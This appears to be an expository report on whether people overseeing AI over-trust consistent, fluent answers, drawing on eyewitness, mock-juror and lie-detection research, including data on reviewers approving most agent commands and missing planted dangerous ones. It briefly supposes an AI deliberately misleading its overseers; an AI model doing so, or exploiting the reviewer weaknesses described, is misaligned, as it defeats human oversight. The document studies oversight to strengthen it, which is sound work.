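# Do people overseeing AI mistake consistency and fluency for truth?

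## What does it mean to judge an AI by how consistent it sounds?

In human oversight of AI, people called overseers judge what an AI system produces in order to train the system, approve its work or decide whether to act on its answer. Overseers often cannot tell directly whether an answer is right, so they judge it by how consistent it is, how smoothly it reads and how certain it sounds. Psychologists call perceptible features like these cues. People who study testimony have long suspected that jurors rely too much on consistency and assume that a witness who never contradicts herself remembers correctly. People who judge AI may also rely too much on consistency.

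### Who the overseers are

Some overseers are raters, whose judgements a developer collects to train or evaluate a model. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) describes firms that contract with lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors to grade answers. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, citing Guardian interviews, describes other raters, at Google, who had no special expertise but had to verify answers on architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One of them reported pressure to work faster while handling topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of a human preference judgement at about a dollar or more, which does not pay for much checking.

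Professionals who review an AI's work may know enough to check it but lack the time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company, about how they check code written by AI agents. The developers complained about the volume of code, the difficulty of following code they had not written, and having to reread everything after each fix. Many relied on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had done what its plan described. One, who had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such habits are, but these developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced firms.

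Another group approves an agent's actions one at a time. The programming agent Claude Code used to ask permission before running many commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify automating the approvals, and the testers were not risking their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Still, catching these commands didn't require rare expertise, and the testers had mostly stopped checking the requests.

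Ordinary users ask chatbots about their health or the law because they do not know the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that chatbots' answers are often fluent and convincing even when wrong.

Regulators nonetheless count on human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that such rules assume reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, and argues that review becomes nominal once output persistently exceeds that capacity. Better models create a further problem that more reviewers would not solve. Researchers call it scalable oversight, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), following Bowman and colleagues, defines as supervising systems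 that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills.

An overseer who knows less than the model can also go wrong without relying on any cue in the text. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and neglect contrary information, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Either can produce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. But someone who accepts every answer because the model is usually right has not been misled by its consistency, so a count of accepted wrong answers is not enough to show that consistency misled anyone.

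### How ratings become training

Raters' judgements affect far more than the answers they rate, because developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model to produce outputs that people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the basic procedure. People rank several possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness, and the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developer uses these rankings to build a reward model, which scores any output, and then adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

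RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert describes it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and compares it with a newer method that rewards a model for answers that can be verified as correct, as in much of mathematics and programming. Human judgement therefore matters most for answers that are hardest to check automatically.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who may stand in for the designers, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. A rater who marks a false claim as true is mistaken, but one who simply prefers a warmer tone is not, so the worry about consistency applies when raters judge facts. Taking a majority vote helps if raters err independently, but it doesn't correct for a misleading cue that sways them all in the same direction. To the extent that such a cue sways raters, Lambert's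 rule of thumb that human feedback is noisy but low in bias would fail.

### Five kinds of consistency

"Consistent" can describe at least five different things about an AI's output.

- Within one answer: a biography gives a chemist's birth year as 1871 and later has her turning twenty in 1899, so the answer is inconsistent.
- Across repeated answers to the same question: a model gives a solvent's boiling point as 78 °C in seven fresh attempts and as 87 °C in three.
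- Across the turns of a conversation: a model recommends one dose of a drug, the user asks whether it is sure, and it recommends half as much.
- Across different models: two models read the same contract and both report that it has no termination clause.
- With outside evidence: a model attributes a ruling to a court, and the court's published judgment confirms it.

Overseers see some of these inconsistencies more often than others. A rater who sees a single answer can notice only contradictions within it. To find the other kinds, she has to repeat the question, continue the conversation, consult a second model or look something up. Kim and colleagues point to a large body of work in which models changed their answers when someone challenged them, reworded the question or just asked again. A person who asks only once won't see these changes. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues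 interviewed did make further comparisons. One gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Another skimmed an agent's summary to see whether its work matched its stated reasons.

Only the comparison with outside evidence uses information that doesn't come from the models. The other four compare AI outputs with each other, and those outputs may all be wrong.

There are also different kinds of inconsistency. *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) follows earlier testimony research in comparing two accounts by the same person detail by detail. A detail may appear in both accounts, only in the first (an omission, or "forgotten" detail in some of the memory literature), or only in the second (a later addition, which that literature calls "reminiscent"). The second account may also contradict the first, in which case at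 least one of the two statements must be false. Omissions don't imply an error in the same way, since a model that lists five side effects of a drug on Monday and four on Tuesday may be right both times. The consistency heuristic, the belief that consistent accounts are true and inconsistent ones false, tends to obscure these distinctions.

All five differ from fluency, which is how easily a reader processes a text, and from expressed confidence, which is how certain the speaker or model sounds. A well-written answer can contradict itself, and an answer that is consistent with itself and with reference books can be clumsy and full of "perhaps". Consistency, fluency and expressed confidence often occur together, so a study meant to isolate consistency has to hold the other two constant.

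### Cues, validity and use

Psychologists have a standard framework for studying how people judge what they cannot observe. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Fritz Heider, who introduced the idea, and Egon Brunswik, who turned it into a tool for measurement. The judge infers a hidden fact from a set of imperfect cues, which act as the lens. The framework covers the links between the cues and the fact, and between the cues and the judgement.

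Kaufmann and colleagues use the example of a 1955 study in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. Kenneth Hammond, who ran the study, also had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, so he could calculate how well each inkblot score predicted IQ, how strongly it influenced each clinician, and how accurate the clinicians were. The median correlation between the clinicians' estimates and the IQ scores was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect.

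For an overseer of AI, the hidden fact is whether the answer is right. Cue validity is how well a cue separates right answers from wrong ones, and cue use is how strongly it influences the overseer. Hudson and colleagues, who applied the model to lie detection, name the four combinations: a useful cue is both valid and used, a useless cue is neither, a missed cue is valid but not used, and a red herring is used but not valid.

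*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a real example of the last two, with language models judging whether reviews were truthful or fake. After post-training, which includes RLHF, every model tested took long, detailed reviews to be truthful, although length and detail had almost no relation to the truth (a correlation of 0.03). All of them ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue (a correlation of −0.33). On another task, recognising AI-written chat messages, most of the post-trained models used the cues backwards, treating signs of AI writing as signs of human writing and vice versa. The fourfold scheme has no name for this.

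Overseers overweight a cue when their use of it exceeds its validity. Suppose that 70% of a model's self-consistent answers are right, compared with 60% of those containing a contradiction. The validity of consistency as a cue is then ten percentage points. If overseers put the chance of being right at 85% for the consistent answers and 45% for the others, their use of the cue is forty points. A red herring is the extreme case, a cue that overseers use even though its validity is zero.

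The comparison is harder to interpret when overseers can only accept or reject answers. Suppose 70% of consistent answers are right, and 40% of contradictory ones are. An overseer who has no other information, and for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad, does best to accept every consistent answer and reject every contradictory one. Her decisions then depend entirely on a moderately valid cue, even though she has no false beliefs about it. Yes-or-no data can therefore make a sensible policy look like overweighting, so it helps to have overseers state probabilities.

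Validity also depends on the particular set of answers being judged. A contradiction may be a strong sign of error in one model's output but nearly useless in another's, and a measurement from studies of witnesses does not apply to either.

Asking people which cues they use is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first reported how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Factuality scored 89 out of 100 on average, just behind helpfulness. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, tracked the ratings at least as closely as the text measures designed to match the seven qualities. Those measures were rough, so the result does not prove that people cared little for facts. It also isn't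 evidence that people overweighted these features, because the ratings show which responses people rewarded, not which were correct. Measuring validity requires ground truth, the correct answer known independently of both the AI and the judge.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

An overseer who learns that she has trusted an AI too much can improve in two ways that are easy to confuse. She can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is sensitivity, or she can become less willing to believe any answer, which is scepticism. The invented figures below show how one overseer does at the start, and how she does after either a general warning that AI makes mistakes or learning what to check. Each time, she judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm.

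| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| After the warning | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| After learning what to check | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

The warning and the lesson each cut the number of wrong answers she accepted from 50 to 31, so they would look equally good in a study that measured nothing else. But she also accepted 15 fewer right answers after the warning and nine more after the lesson.

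The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which researchers developed for problems such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. The theory assumes that each answer leaves the overseer with an impression of some strength, that right answers leave stronger impressions on average, and that she accepts whatever passes her threshold. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, two formulas recover what is going on from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

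d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The first measure, d-prime, is the distance between the average impressions left by right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Zero means that she cannot tell them apart. The second, the criterion, locates her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages: negative values mean that she accepts readily, positive ones that she is hard to convince. At the start, z(0.84) − z(0.50) gives 0.99. After the warning d-prime is still 0.99, and only the criterion has moved. (Some researchers count catching an error as the hit, which leaves d-prime unchanged and flips the sign of c. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need a small correction, because z is then infinite.)

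Whether extra scepticism helps depends on how often the AI is right. When half the AI's answers are right, the warning raises the overseer's share of correct decisions from 67% to 69%. When 90% are right, it lowers that share from 81% to 69%. For the same reason, an approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people check. The 97% that Anthropic reported could come from careful users who see almost nothing but safe commands, or from users who approve everything. Only the results from the planted commands begin to distinguish these explanations.

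The comparison with jurors suggests that when overseers cannot check an answer, they give its consistency more weight than is justified by how well consistency indicates accuracy, as jurors are said to do with witnesses. This hypothesis could be wrong in several ways. Jurors may be less credulous than their reputation suggests. Consistency may be a better guide to a model's accuracy than to a witness's. Overseers may read too quickly to notice contradictions, and so fail to use consistency as a cue. Or what looks like trust in consistency may be deference to the machine or a liking for smooth prose.

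## Are witnesses who contradict themselves less accurate, and do jurors think so?

Jurors rely too much on consistency if it sways them more than its link to accuracy justifies. To find out whether they do, psychologists have studied how people react to inconsistent witnesses and, separately, how accurate those witnesses are. Most of this work concerns honest witnesses who may misremember, not liars, who have a reason to keep their stories consistent.

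### What people believe

Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, asked potential jurors how strongly various behaviours on the witness stand indicated whether testimony was accurate. The jurors rated contradicting an earlier statement as the strongest sign of inaccuracy. A review by Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013), *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, reports that police officers, lawyers and judges have given the same answer in similar surveys. They all ranked inconsistency above low confidence, exaggeration and testimony out of chronological order.

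American courts encourage jurors to believe that witnesses who contradict themselves are less accurate. Fisher and colleagues quote a standard federal instruction under which jurors should consider whether a witness testified inconsistently on the stand, and whether anything she said, did or failed to say at another time conflicts with her testimony. The phrase "failed to say" also covers details she left out earlier and added later. Lawyers learn to exploit both contradictions and additions. The review also quotes a 1991 manual for advocates whose author recommends finding a true inconsistency in a witness's evidence or, if there is none, manufacturing one.

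### Mock trials

People may tell a survey that inconsistency matters and then ignore it when they reach a verdict, as the earliest experiments suggested. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) describe two of them in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*. In 1986 Lindsay and colleagues played students an audiotaped trial in which the witness had first called the culprit blonde and then picked out a dark-haired defendant. The discrepancy did not significantly change the verdicts. In 1989 Leippe and Romanczyk used a written summary of a trial. Inconsistencies made a six-year-old witness less credible but not an adult one, and did not significantly change the verdict in either case.

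Berman and colleagues suspected that a single discrepancy was too weak a test. They showed 100 students a 25-minute video of a bank teller testifying about a robbery. In the inconsistent versions, the defence lawyer confronted her with different answers from an earlier interview. She admitted giving each one but stood by her current answer. Some students heard four contradictions about central details, such as the colour of the robber's jacket and whether he was clean-shaven. Others heard four about peripheral details, such as the model of his car and whether a security guard was present. Another group heard all eight.

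When the teller was consistent, 32% of the students voted to convict, compared with 20% after the peripheral contradictions, 12% after the central ones and 8% after both. Each group had only 25 members, so the fall from 32% to 12% amounts to five people, and only the central contradictions had a statistically significant effect. Contradictions about the car and the guard lowered the students' ratings of her accuracy at least as much as contradictions about the robber's appearance. The students seem to have reasoned that a witness who was wrong about a car could also be wrong about what the robber looked like.

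A larger experiment produced a larger effect. Berman (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decisionmaking*, a doctoral dissertation that became an article by Berman and Cutler (1996), tested 200 students and 100 members of the public who were eligible for jury service. They watched a fuller version of the robbery trial, with opening statements, other witnesses and a judge's instructions. The eyewitness's identification of the defendant was the main evidence against him. Her testimony varied on four points, one of which was whether the robber wore a gold chain:

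| Version of the trial | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Consistent testimony | 69% |
| Details that she had not mentioned before the trial | 37% |
| Contradictions between her testimony and earlier statements | 20% |
| Contradictions within her testimony | 20% |

Every kind of inconsistency significantly reduced convictions. The difference between 37% and 20% was not significant, although participants rated the witness as more effective when she had only added details than when she had contradicted herself. Overall, members of the public convicted more often than students, but inconsistency affected the two groups similarly.

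These jurors clearly took contradictions into account, but the defence lawyer had pointed out every one. An overseer reading a long AI answer usually has to find them unaided. Berman warns that a 35-minute trial may exaggerate the effect by making the eyewitness too prominent. The participants also reached their verdicts without deliberating.

Convictions fell by 49 percentage points, but belief in the defendant's guilt may have fallen by less. A juror who needs to be nearly certain before convicting may change her vote after a small change in her estimate, and so may an overseer who can only accept or reject an answer. On a scale from 0 to 6 that combined the probability of guilt with the strength of each side's case, the average rating fell from 3.8 to about 2.6, a fifth of the scale, when the witness contradicted herself.

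Contradictions seem to matter less in confessions. Holt and Palmer (2020), in *The variable influence of confession inconsistencies*, found that mock jurors thought a suspect less likely to be guilty when his confession got facts about the crime wrong, but not when he contradicted himself. They tested the two kinds of flaw in separate experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive. An earlier paper, *Inconsistencies undermine the credibility of confession evidence*, similarly found in two experiments with 245 participants that confessions that conflicted with verifiable facts led to fewer guilty verdicts. In both sets of experiments, the effect seemed to depend partly on whether jurors thought of a reason other than guilt for the confession. A factual error suggests one, since an innocent person would not know the details of the crime, whereas a suspect who changes his story may simply look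 guilty. People therefore judge a contradiction by how they explain it, rather than applying the consistency heuristic mechanically.

### How accurate inconsistent details are

The mock trials can't show whether jurors were right to doubt the witness, because there was no real robbery for her to remember. To test whether witnesses who contradict themselves are less accurate, researchers show people an event, question them about it twice, and compare both accounts with what happened.

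In *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, Gilbert and Fisher (2006) had 168 students watch a three-minute video of a simulated robbery, write down what they remembered, and do so again two days later. In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) had trained interviewers question 80 people twice about a film of a man stalking a woman. In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015) had 84 German police students describe a filmed theft on the day they saw it and a week later. They also asked 81 Dutch detectives, with almost 20 years' experience on average, to watch the film and estimate how accurate the witnesses would be. The table gives the percentage of details that were correct. The figures for the robbery video come from the review by Fisher and colleagues.

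| | Consistent | Omitted later | Added later | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and Fisher | 95 | 93 | 87 | 49 |
| Odinot and colleagues | 88 | about 70 | about 70 | too few to score |
| Krix and colleagues, witnesses | 92 | 86 | 86 | 40 |
| Krix and colleagues, detectives' estimates | 55 | 38 | 29 | 25 |

Consistent details were the most accurate in all three experiments, so the common belief is partly right. But omissions and later additions were much closer in accuracy to consistent details than to contradictions, except perhaps in the stalking film, where they fell further below consistent details.

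The 49% accuracy for contradictory statements is close to the highest possible. If a witness describes the robber as clean-shaven in one account and bearded in the other, at least one description is wrong, so average accuracy on such points cannot exceed 50%. An average of 49% implies that one of the two statements was right in about 98% of the pairs. Some contradictions guarantee one right answer, since a guard, for example, was either present or not. But someone who knew only that a witness had changed an answer could not tell which version was right.

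The 50% limit applies to the average accuracy of both accounts, not to either one alone. A witness who changed her answers only to correct mistakes would be right every time she changed one. Krix and colleagues scored only the second account and treat 50% as the limit there too, but that doesn't follow. The changed answers could have been more than 50% accurate, so their 40% result is informative. When these witnesses changed an answer, the new one was wrong more often than right.

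Details that a witness adds later look suspicious because people expect memory to fade. The usual explanation for these additions is that recall depends on the cues available at the time, so a new question can bring back a detail that an earlier one did not. Gilbert and Fisher tested this by varying the instructions. Some students recounted the robbery in chronological order on one occasion and in reverse on the other, or took the police officer's perspective and then the robber's. They added more new details than students who received the same instructions twice. Overall, 98% of the students added at least two.

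The detectives gave contradictions too little weight and later additions far too much. Contradictory details were 52 percentage points less accurate than consistent ones, but the detectives expected a gap of only 30. Later additions were six points less accurate than consistent details, but the detectives expected 26. Comparing odds instead of percentages leads to the same conclusion. Almost half of the detectives said they distrusted new details because outside sources, such as press reports or conversations with other witnesses, might have influenced them. There were no press reports of this theft and nobody had asked the witnesses leading questions, though the worry is reasonable in a real investigation.

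The detectives' estimates are rough, however. They put the overall accuracy of the second account at 27%, but their estimates for the separate kinds of detail imply more than 40%. Some may have estimated how much of the film a witness would remember instead of how much of her account would be true, even though the questionnaire explained the difference. This makes their generally low estimates hard to interpret. Their ratings of later additions and contradictions are more informative, because they rated both almost equally low when one was more than twice as accurate as the other.

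Some advice to investigators now reflects these findings. The British research centre CREST tells interviewers in its guide *When does inconsistency matter?* to identify the type of inconsistency before judging accuracy, because only some types make an error more likely.

### What a contradiction implies about the rest of the testimony

A lawyer who catches a witness in a contradiction about a jacket usually wants the jury to doubt her identification of the defendant too. It therefore matters whether witnesses who contradict themselves are less accurate in general.

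In their second study, Brewer and colleagues showed witnesses a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart. They measured consistency by counting direct contradictions and by how far the two interviews agreed in detail. No single measure explained more than 10% of the variance in overall accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. Combining contradictions with overall agreement improved the prediction somewhat. Fisher and colleagues report that the correlation between witnesses' inconsistency and inaccuracy was generally between 0 and 0.35 in their experiments, whether the contradictions concerned important or trivial details. Odinot and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between consistency and accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

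In many trials, including Berman's mock ones, the main question is whether the witness has identified the right person. Berman cites Fisher and Cutler's analysis of 612 attempts to pick someone out of a set of photographs. People who had described that person more consistently were barely more likely to choose correctly, with an average correlation of 0.10.

Witnesses who contradict themselves are almost as accurate overall as other witnesses, even though their contradictory statements are much less accurate than the rest, partly because those statements are a small share of what they say. Suppose two witnesses each make 100 statements, and 90% of their non-contradictory statements are right. If one never contradicts herself and the other makes six contradictory statements, three of which are right, their overall accuracy is 90% and about 88%. In the theft experiment, contradictions made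 up only about 3% of the details in the second account, while the detectives expected 19% to 30%.

The arithmetic depends on the second witness being as accurate as the first about everything else, and Fisher and colleagues argue that this is roughly true. They propose that people remember the parts of a complex event almost independently. A witness may have looked closely at the robber's gun and hardly at his face, so her mistake about his beard is little reason to doubt her description of the gun. Brewer and colleagues found support for this when they divided testimony into descriptions of the offender, the offender's actions, descriptions of bystanders, the bystanders' actions, and objects. Accuracy in one category did not predict accuracy in another. These findings are about human memory, and a language model's errors need not follow the same pattern.

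### The case for distrusting inconsistent people

Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, challenge the view that inconsistency reveals almost nothing about the rest of what a person recalls. They suspected that eyewitness experiments had missed a real relationship because testimony is hard to score. If a witness mentions trousers in one interview and jeans in the next, a scorer could count the jeans as a repeated detail or a new one. Details also differ in importance, and people can sometimes deduce one from another. To avoid these problems, they had people memorise lists of separate objects.

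In their first experiment, 77 students saw 60 simple drawings, one at a time, and later had five minutes to type the names of as many as they could remember. One group took its first test after three minutes of a computer game, with further tests after similar breaks. The other group played for 11 minutes first, so its first test came at about the same delay as the first group's second. In earlier work, people first reported additions after a longer delay than omitted details, so additions might have been less accurate only because more time had passed. With two groups, the researchers could compare additions and omissions that people had first reported at the same delay. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 150 students, who spent five minutes looking at 40 real objects on a table.

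Consistently recalled items were 91% accurate in the first experiment and 87% in the second. Omissions and later additions were between 63% and 73% accurate, with no significant difference between the two. As in the eyewitness studies, the researchers found no special reason to distrust a detail because it came late, but both kinds of inconsistent items were noticeably less accurate than in the robbery and theft experiments.

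More importantly, students who omitted or added more items between tests were less accurate on the items they recalled consistently. The correlation was −0.76 in the first experiment and −0.46 in the second. Stanley and Benjamin think this reflects how sure people need to be before they report a memory. People who need less certainty write down more doubtful items, which are more often wrong and more likely to appear on one test but not another. Inconsistency would then be a sign that someone guesses readily, which would affect the accuracy of everything they report.

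A few students produced much of the correlation. When the researchers excluded those with extreme scores, it shrank to −0.30 in the first experiment, where they excluded only four, and to −0.23 in the second. It isn't obvious whether to exclude them. Including them makes the relationship look stronger than it is for almost everyone, but a juror might reasonably distrust an unusually inconsistent witness. So Stanley and Benjamin recommend suspicion only of witnesses with an excessive number of inconsistencies, since nearly everyone has some.

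Without the extreme cases, inconsistency explained about 9% of the variance in accuracy in one experiment and 5% in the other. Brewer and colleagues had put the maximum for any single measure at 10%. The two camps therefore disagree more about how to describe the relationship than about its size. A correlation of 0.16 among 80 witnesses is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the true correlation is zero.

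List learning also leaves out contradictions, which jurors care about most. A student who types "hammer" on one test and not on the next has omitted an item, and she has almost no way to contradict herself. The students also had no time to hear other people's versions, no pressure to answer and no penalty for being wrong. Eyewitness experiments are messier, but they include contradictions and resemble what jurors have to judge.

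The theft experiment is a useful check because Krix and colleagues counted contradictions and later additions separately. The number of later additions had almost no relationship with a witness's overall accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), and Gilbert and Fisher also found no significant relationship. That counts against extending the list-learning result to witnesses who merely remember more the second time. This may be because the witnesses in the theft experiment were told not to guess, which would have reduced differences in how readily they reported doubtful memories.

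Witnesses who contradicted themselves more often were less accurate overall, with a correlation of −0.50. Part of this correlation is automatic, because contradictory statements are themselves inaccurate and count towards the total. When Krix and colleagues removed those statements, the number of contradictions still correlated at −0.32 with the accuracy of the rest of the second account. So either memories of different parts of an event are not fully independent, or some people are more careful about what they report.

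The practical effect is still small. Witnesses' overall accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If the accuracy of their uncontradicted details varied about as much, a correlation of −0.32 means that a witness whose contradiction rate was one standard deviation above average would be about 1.5 points less accurate than average on everything else. Real witnesses face longer delays and worse viewing conditions, so their accuracy probably varies more than that of police students who watched the same film. A contradiction might then indicate a larger difference in accuracy.

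So jurors are right to distrust a statement that the witness herself has contradicted. They appear to go wrong when they treat a new detail like a contradiction, and when they let contradictions about a gold chain or a car decide whether they believe she recognised the robber. The evidence for the second error is indirect, because the mock trials measured verdicts without establishing whether the witness was accurate, and the memory experiments had no jurors. Krix and colleagues compared people's estimates with the witnesses' actual accuracy, as Oeberst had earlier with students, but neither experiment asked people how far to trust a witness who had contradicted herself.

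## Do liars contradict themselves more than honest people?

Honest witnesses can contradict themselves because their memories are imperfect. People expect liars to contradict themselves too, by losing track of the story they chose to tell. When the psychologists Leif Strömwall and Pär Anders Granhag surveyed legal professionals, 82% of police officers, 72% of prosecutors and 74% of judges said that truthful stories are more consistent than lies. If these professionals are right, inconsistency could help overseers catch an AI that misleads them on purpose as well as one that makes mistakes.

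### Why a liar may be more consistent

In 1999 Granhag and Strömwall gave a reason to doubt this belief, the repeat-versus-reconstruct hypothesis. A liar knows that contradictions look bad, so she prepares a story, remembers what she said and repeats it. An honest person goes back to her memory each time, and like the eyewitnesses in the memory experiments, she drops some details and adds others. She also feels less need to rehearse, because honest people tend to assume that others will see they are telling the truth.

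Cahill, Fisher and Rivard tested whether liars rehearse more than honest people. They sent some participants to a campus bookshop to do a few tasks and asked others to pretend they had been there. Before the interview, everyone spent five minutes in a waiting room with a book of cartoons, which they could rate for humour if they liked. The liars rated fewer cartoons and were more likely to say they had spent the time rehearsing.

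A script helps a liar only if she has had time to prepare it and gets the questions she prepared for. She may not remember an improvised answer a week later. Interviewers can exploit this by asking unexpected questions, so the hypothesis mainly describes ordinary interviews, in which someone asks the suspect what happened and later asks again.

### What the experiments found

*The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2014) reviews the experiments on liars' consistency. In a typical one, also described in *Deception among pairs* (Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson, 2003), ten pairs of people had lunch together and ten other pairs invented a lunch. The researchers interviewed each person twice and found only three contradictions in all the interviews. Liars and truth tellers repeated and omitted similar amounts, but the truth tellers added significantly more new information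 in the second interview. The 120 students who rated the statements found the liars' slightly more consistent, but the difference was not significant.

Other experiments gave similar results. Eleven-year-olds who had seen a magician's show dropped and added more details between interviews than children who had only imagined it. Six pairs of adults who invented a trip to the zoo agreed with each other more than six pairs who had gone. But in an experiment with a staged violent incident, the liars added more details than the truth tellers. Vredeveldt and colleagues suggest that this was because the truth tellers, unusually, had plenty of time to prepare. If so, people were consistent because they had a prepared story, whether or not it was true.

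The review found that in standard interviews, adult liars were usually as consistent as truth tellers or more so. The exception was when researchers compared statements with outside evidence, where liars were as consistent as truth tellers or less so. The best support for the common belief that liars contradict themselves more came from experiments with automated questioning, in which the odds of a consistent answer were roughly seven to ten times higher for truth tellers than for unrehearsed liars.

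*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* covers more of this research, pooling 257 results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The second column below gives the difference between truth tellers and liars in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean truth tellers were more consistent. The third column gives this difference as the chance that a randomly chosen truth teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, assuming consistency is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. With no difference, the chance would be 50%.

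| What the researchers compared | Difference | Chance that the truth teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

There is good evidence that liars and truth tellers differ little or not at all in consistency between two statements by the same person, since the data were almost ten times as likely if the two groups were equally consistent than if they differed. This also counts against the earlier review's preferred view that liars are generally more consistent. The small difference within single statements came mainly from contradictions, which were rare, and the result for statements by groups was too uncertain to show whether liars and truth tellers differed. Only outside evidence separated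 liars from truth tellers well, particularly when interviewers revealed it late or gradually.

Most participants in this research are students whom an experimenter has told to lie, with nothing serious at stake. Real suspects may prepare more carefully, or panic. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that liars' interview strategies sometimes preserve one kind of consistency only by sacrificing one or more others. For example, a suspect whose first account conflicts with the evidence can match the evidence only by contradicting herself.

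### Judges disagree about what is consistent

Even if consistency were a good cue, people would have to recognise it. Granhag and Strömwall, in a study recounted by Hudson and colleagues, showed 125 people videos of the same suspect in three successive interrogations and asked whether he was lying. Consistency was the most common reason they gave, cited by 78 of them, but 38 of the 78 called his statements consistent and 40 called them inconsistent. If all 78 treated consistency as a sign of truth and inconsistency as a sign of lying, at most 40 of them could have been right, whether or not he was lying.

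The judges may have noticed different things, since three accounts of one event will contain both repetitions and changes. Or some may have first decided whether they believed the suspect, then described his statements to match.

Hudson and colleagues examined these judgements with the lens model. They first asked 17 people to describe a happy event from the past two years, either a real one or one the researchers had made up, such as spending Christmas on a beach. Each person told the story to an interviewer twice, a week apart. Trained coders counted the details in the transcripts and compared the two accounts. True and false stories did not differ significantly in the amount of detail or in the number of repetitions, omissions, later additions or contradictions.

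The researchers recruited 285 people through social media and gave each of them four pairs of transcripts, drawn at random from a pool of 16. The readers knew that each pair came from one person, who had either told the truth both times or lied both times. They judged whether each pair was honest, then rated its detail, its overall consistency and the four components that the coders had counted.

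Their verdicts were right 50.88% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognised 66% of the true stories. If they saw equal numbers of true and false stories, they recognised only about 36% of the false ones, so they believed about two-thirds of both kinds. People usually do slightly better. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), which pooled results from 24,483 judges, puts average accuracy at 54%, with 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly classified.

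Perceived consistency was the strongest predictor of belief, with a coefficient more than four times that of perceived detail. Readers also tended to believe stories in which they saw more repetitions, fewer contradictions and fewer omissions. Details added later had no significant effect by the study's strict standard, although detectives had distrusted such details in the theft experiment. Readers agreed with the coders to some extent about the amount of detail and the later additions, but not significantly about repetitions, omissions or contradictions.

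Hudson and colleagues interpret these results as showing that perceived consistency influenced the verdicts. But the readers gave their verdicts before they rated the cues, so someone who had just called a story a lie may have been more likely to see contradictions in it. The correlations cannot separate this effect from the consistency heuristic. The researchers recommend a follow-up that would help separate them, in which they would write the statements themselves and vary only the consistency.

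Before the task, the readers rated how useful different cues were for detecting lies. These ratings were almost unrelated to which cues predicted their verdicts. Only the correlation for later additions was significant, at −0.17. Hudson and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between the ratings and the verdicts, but on the scales they describe, a negative correlation could mean that readers who considered additions suspicious did treat them as signs of lying. Even so, the correlation would explain only 3% of the variation between readers.

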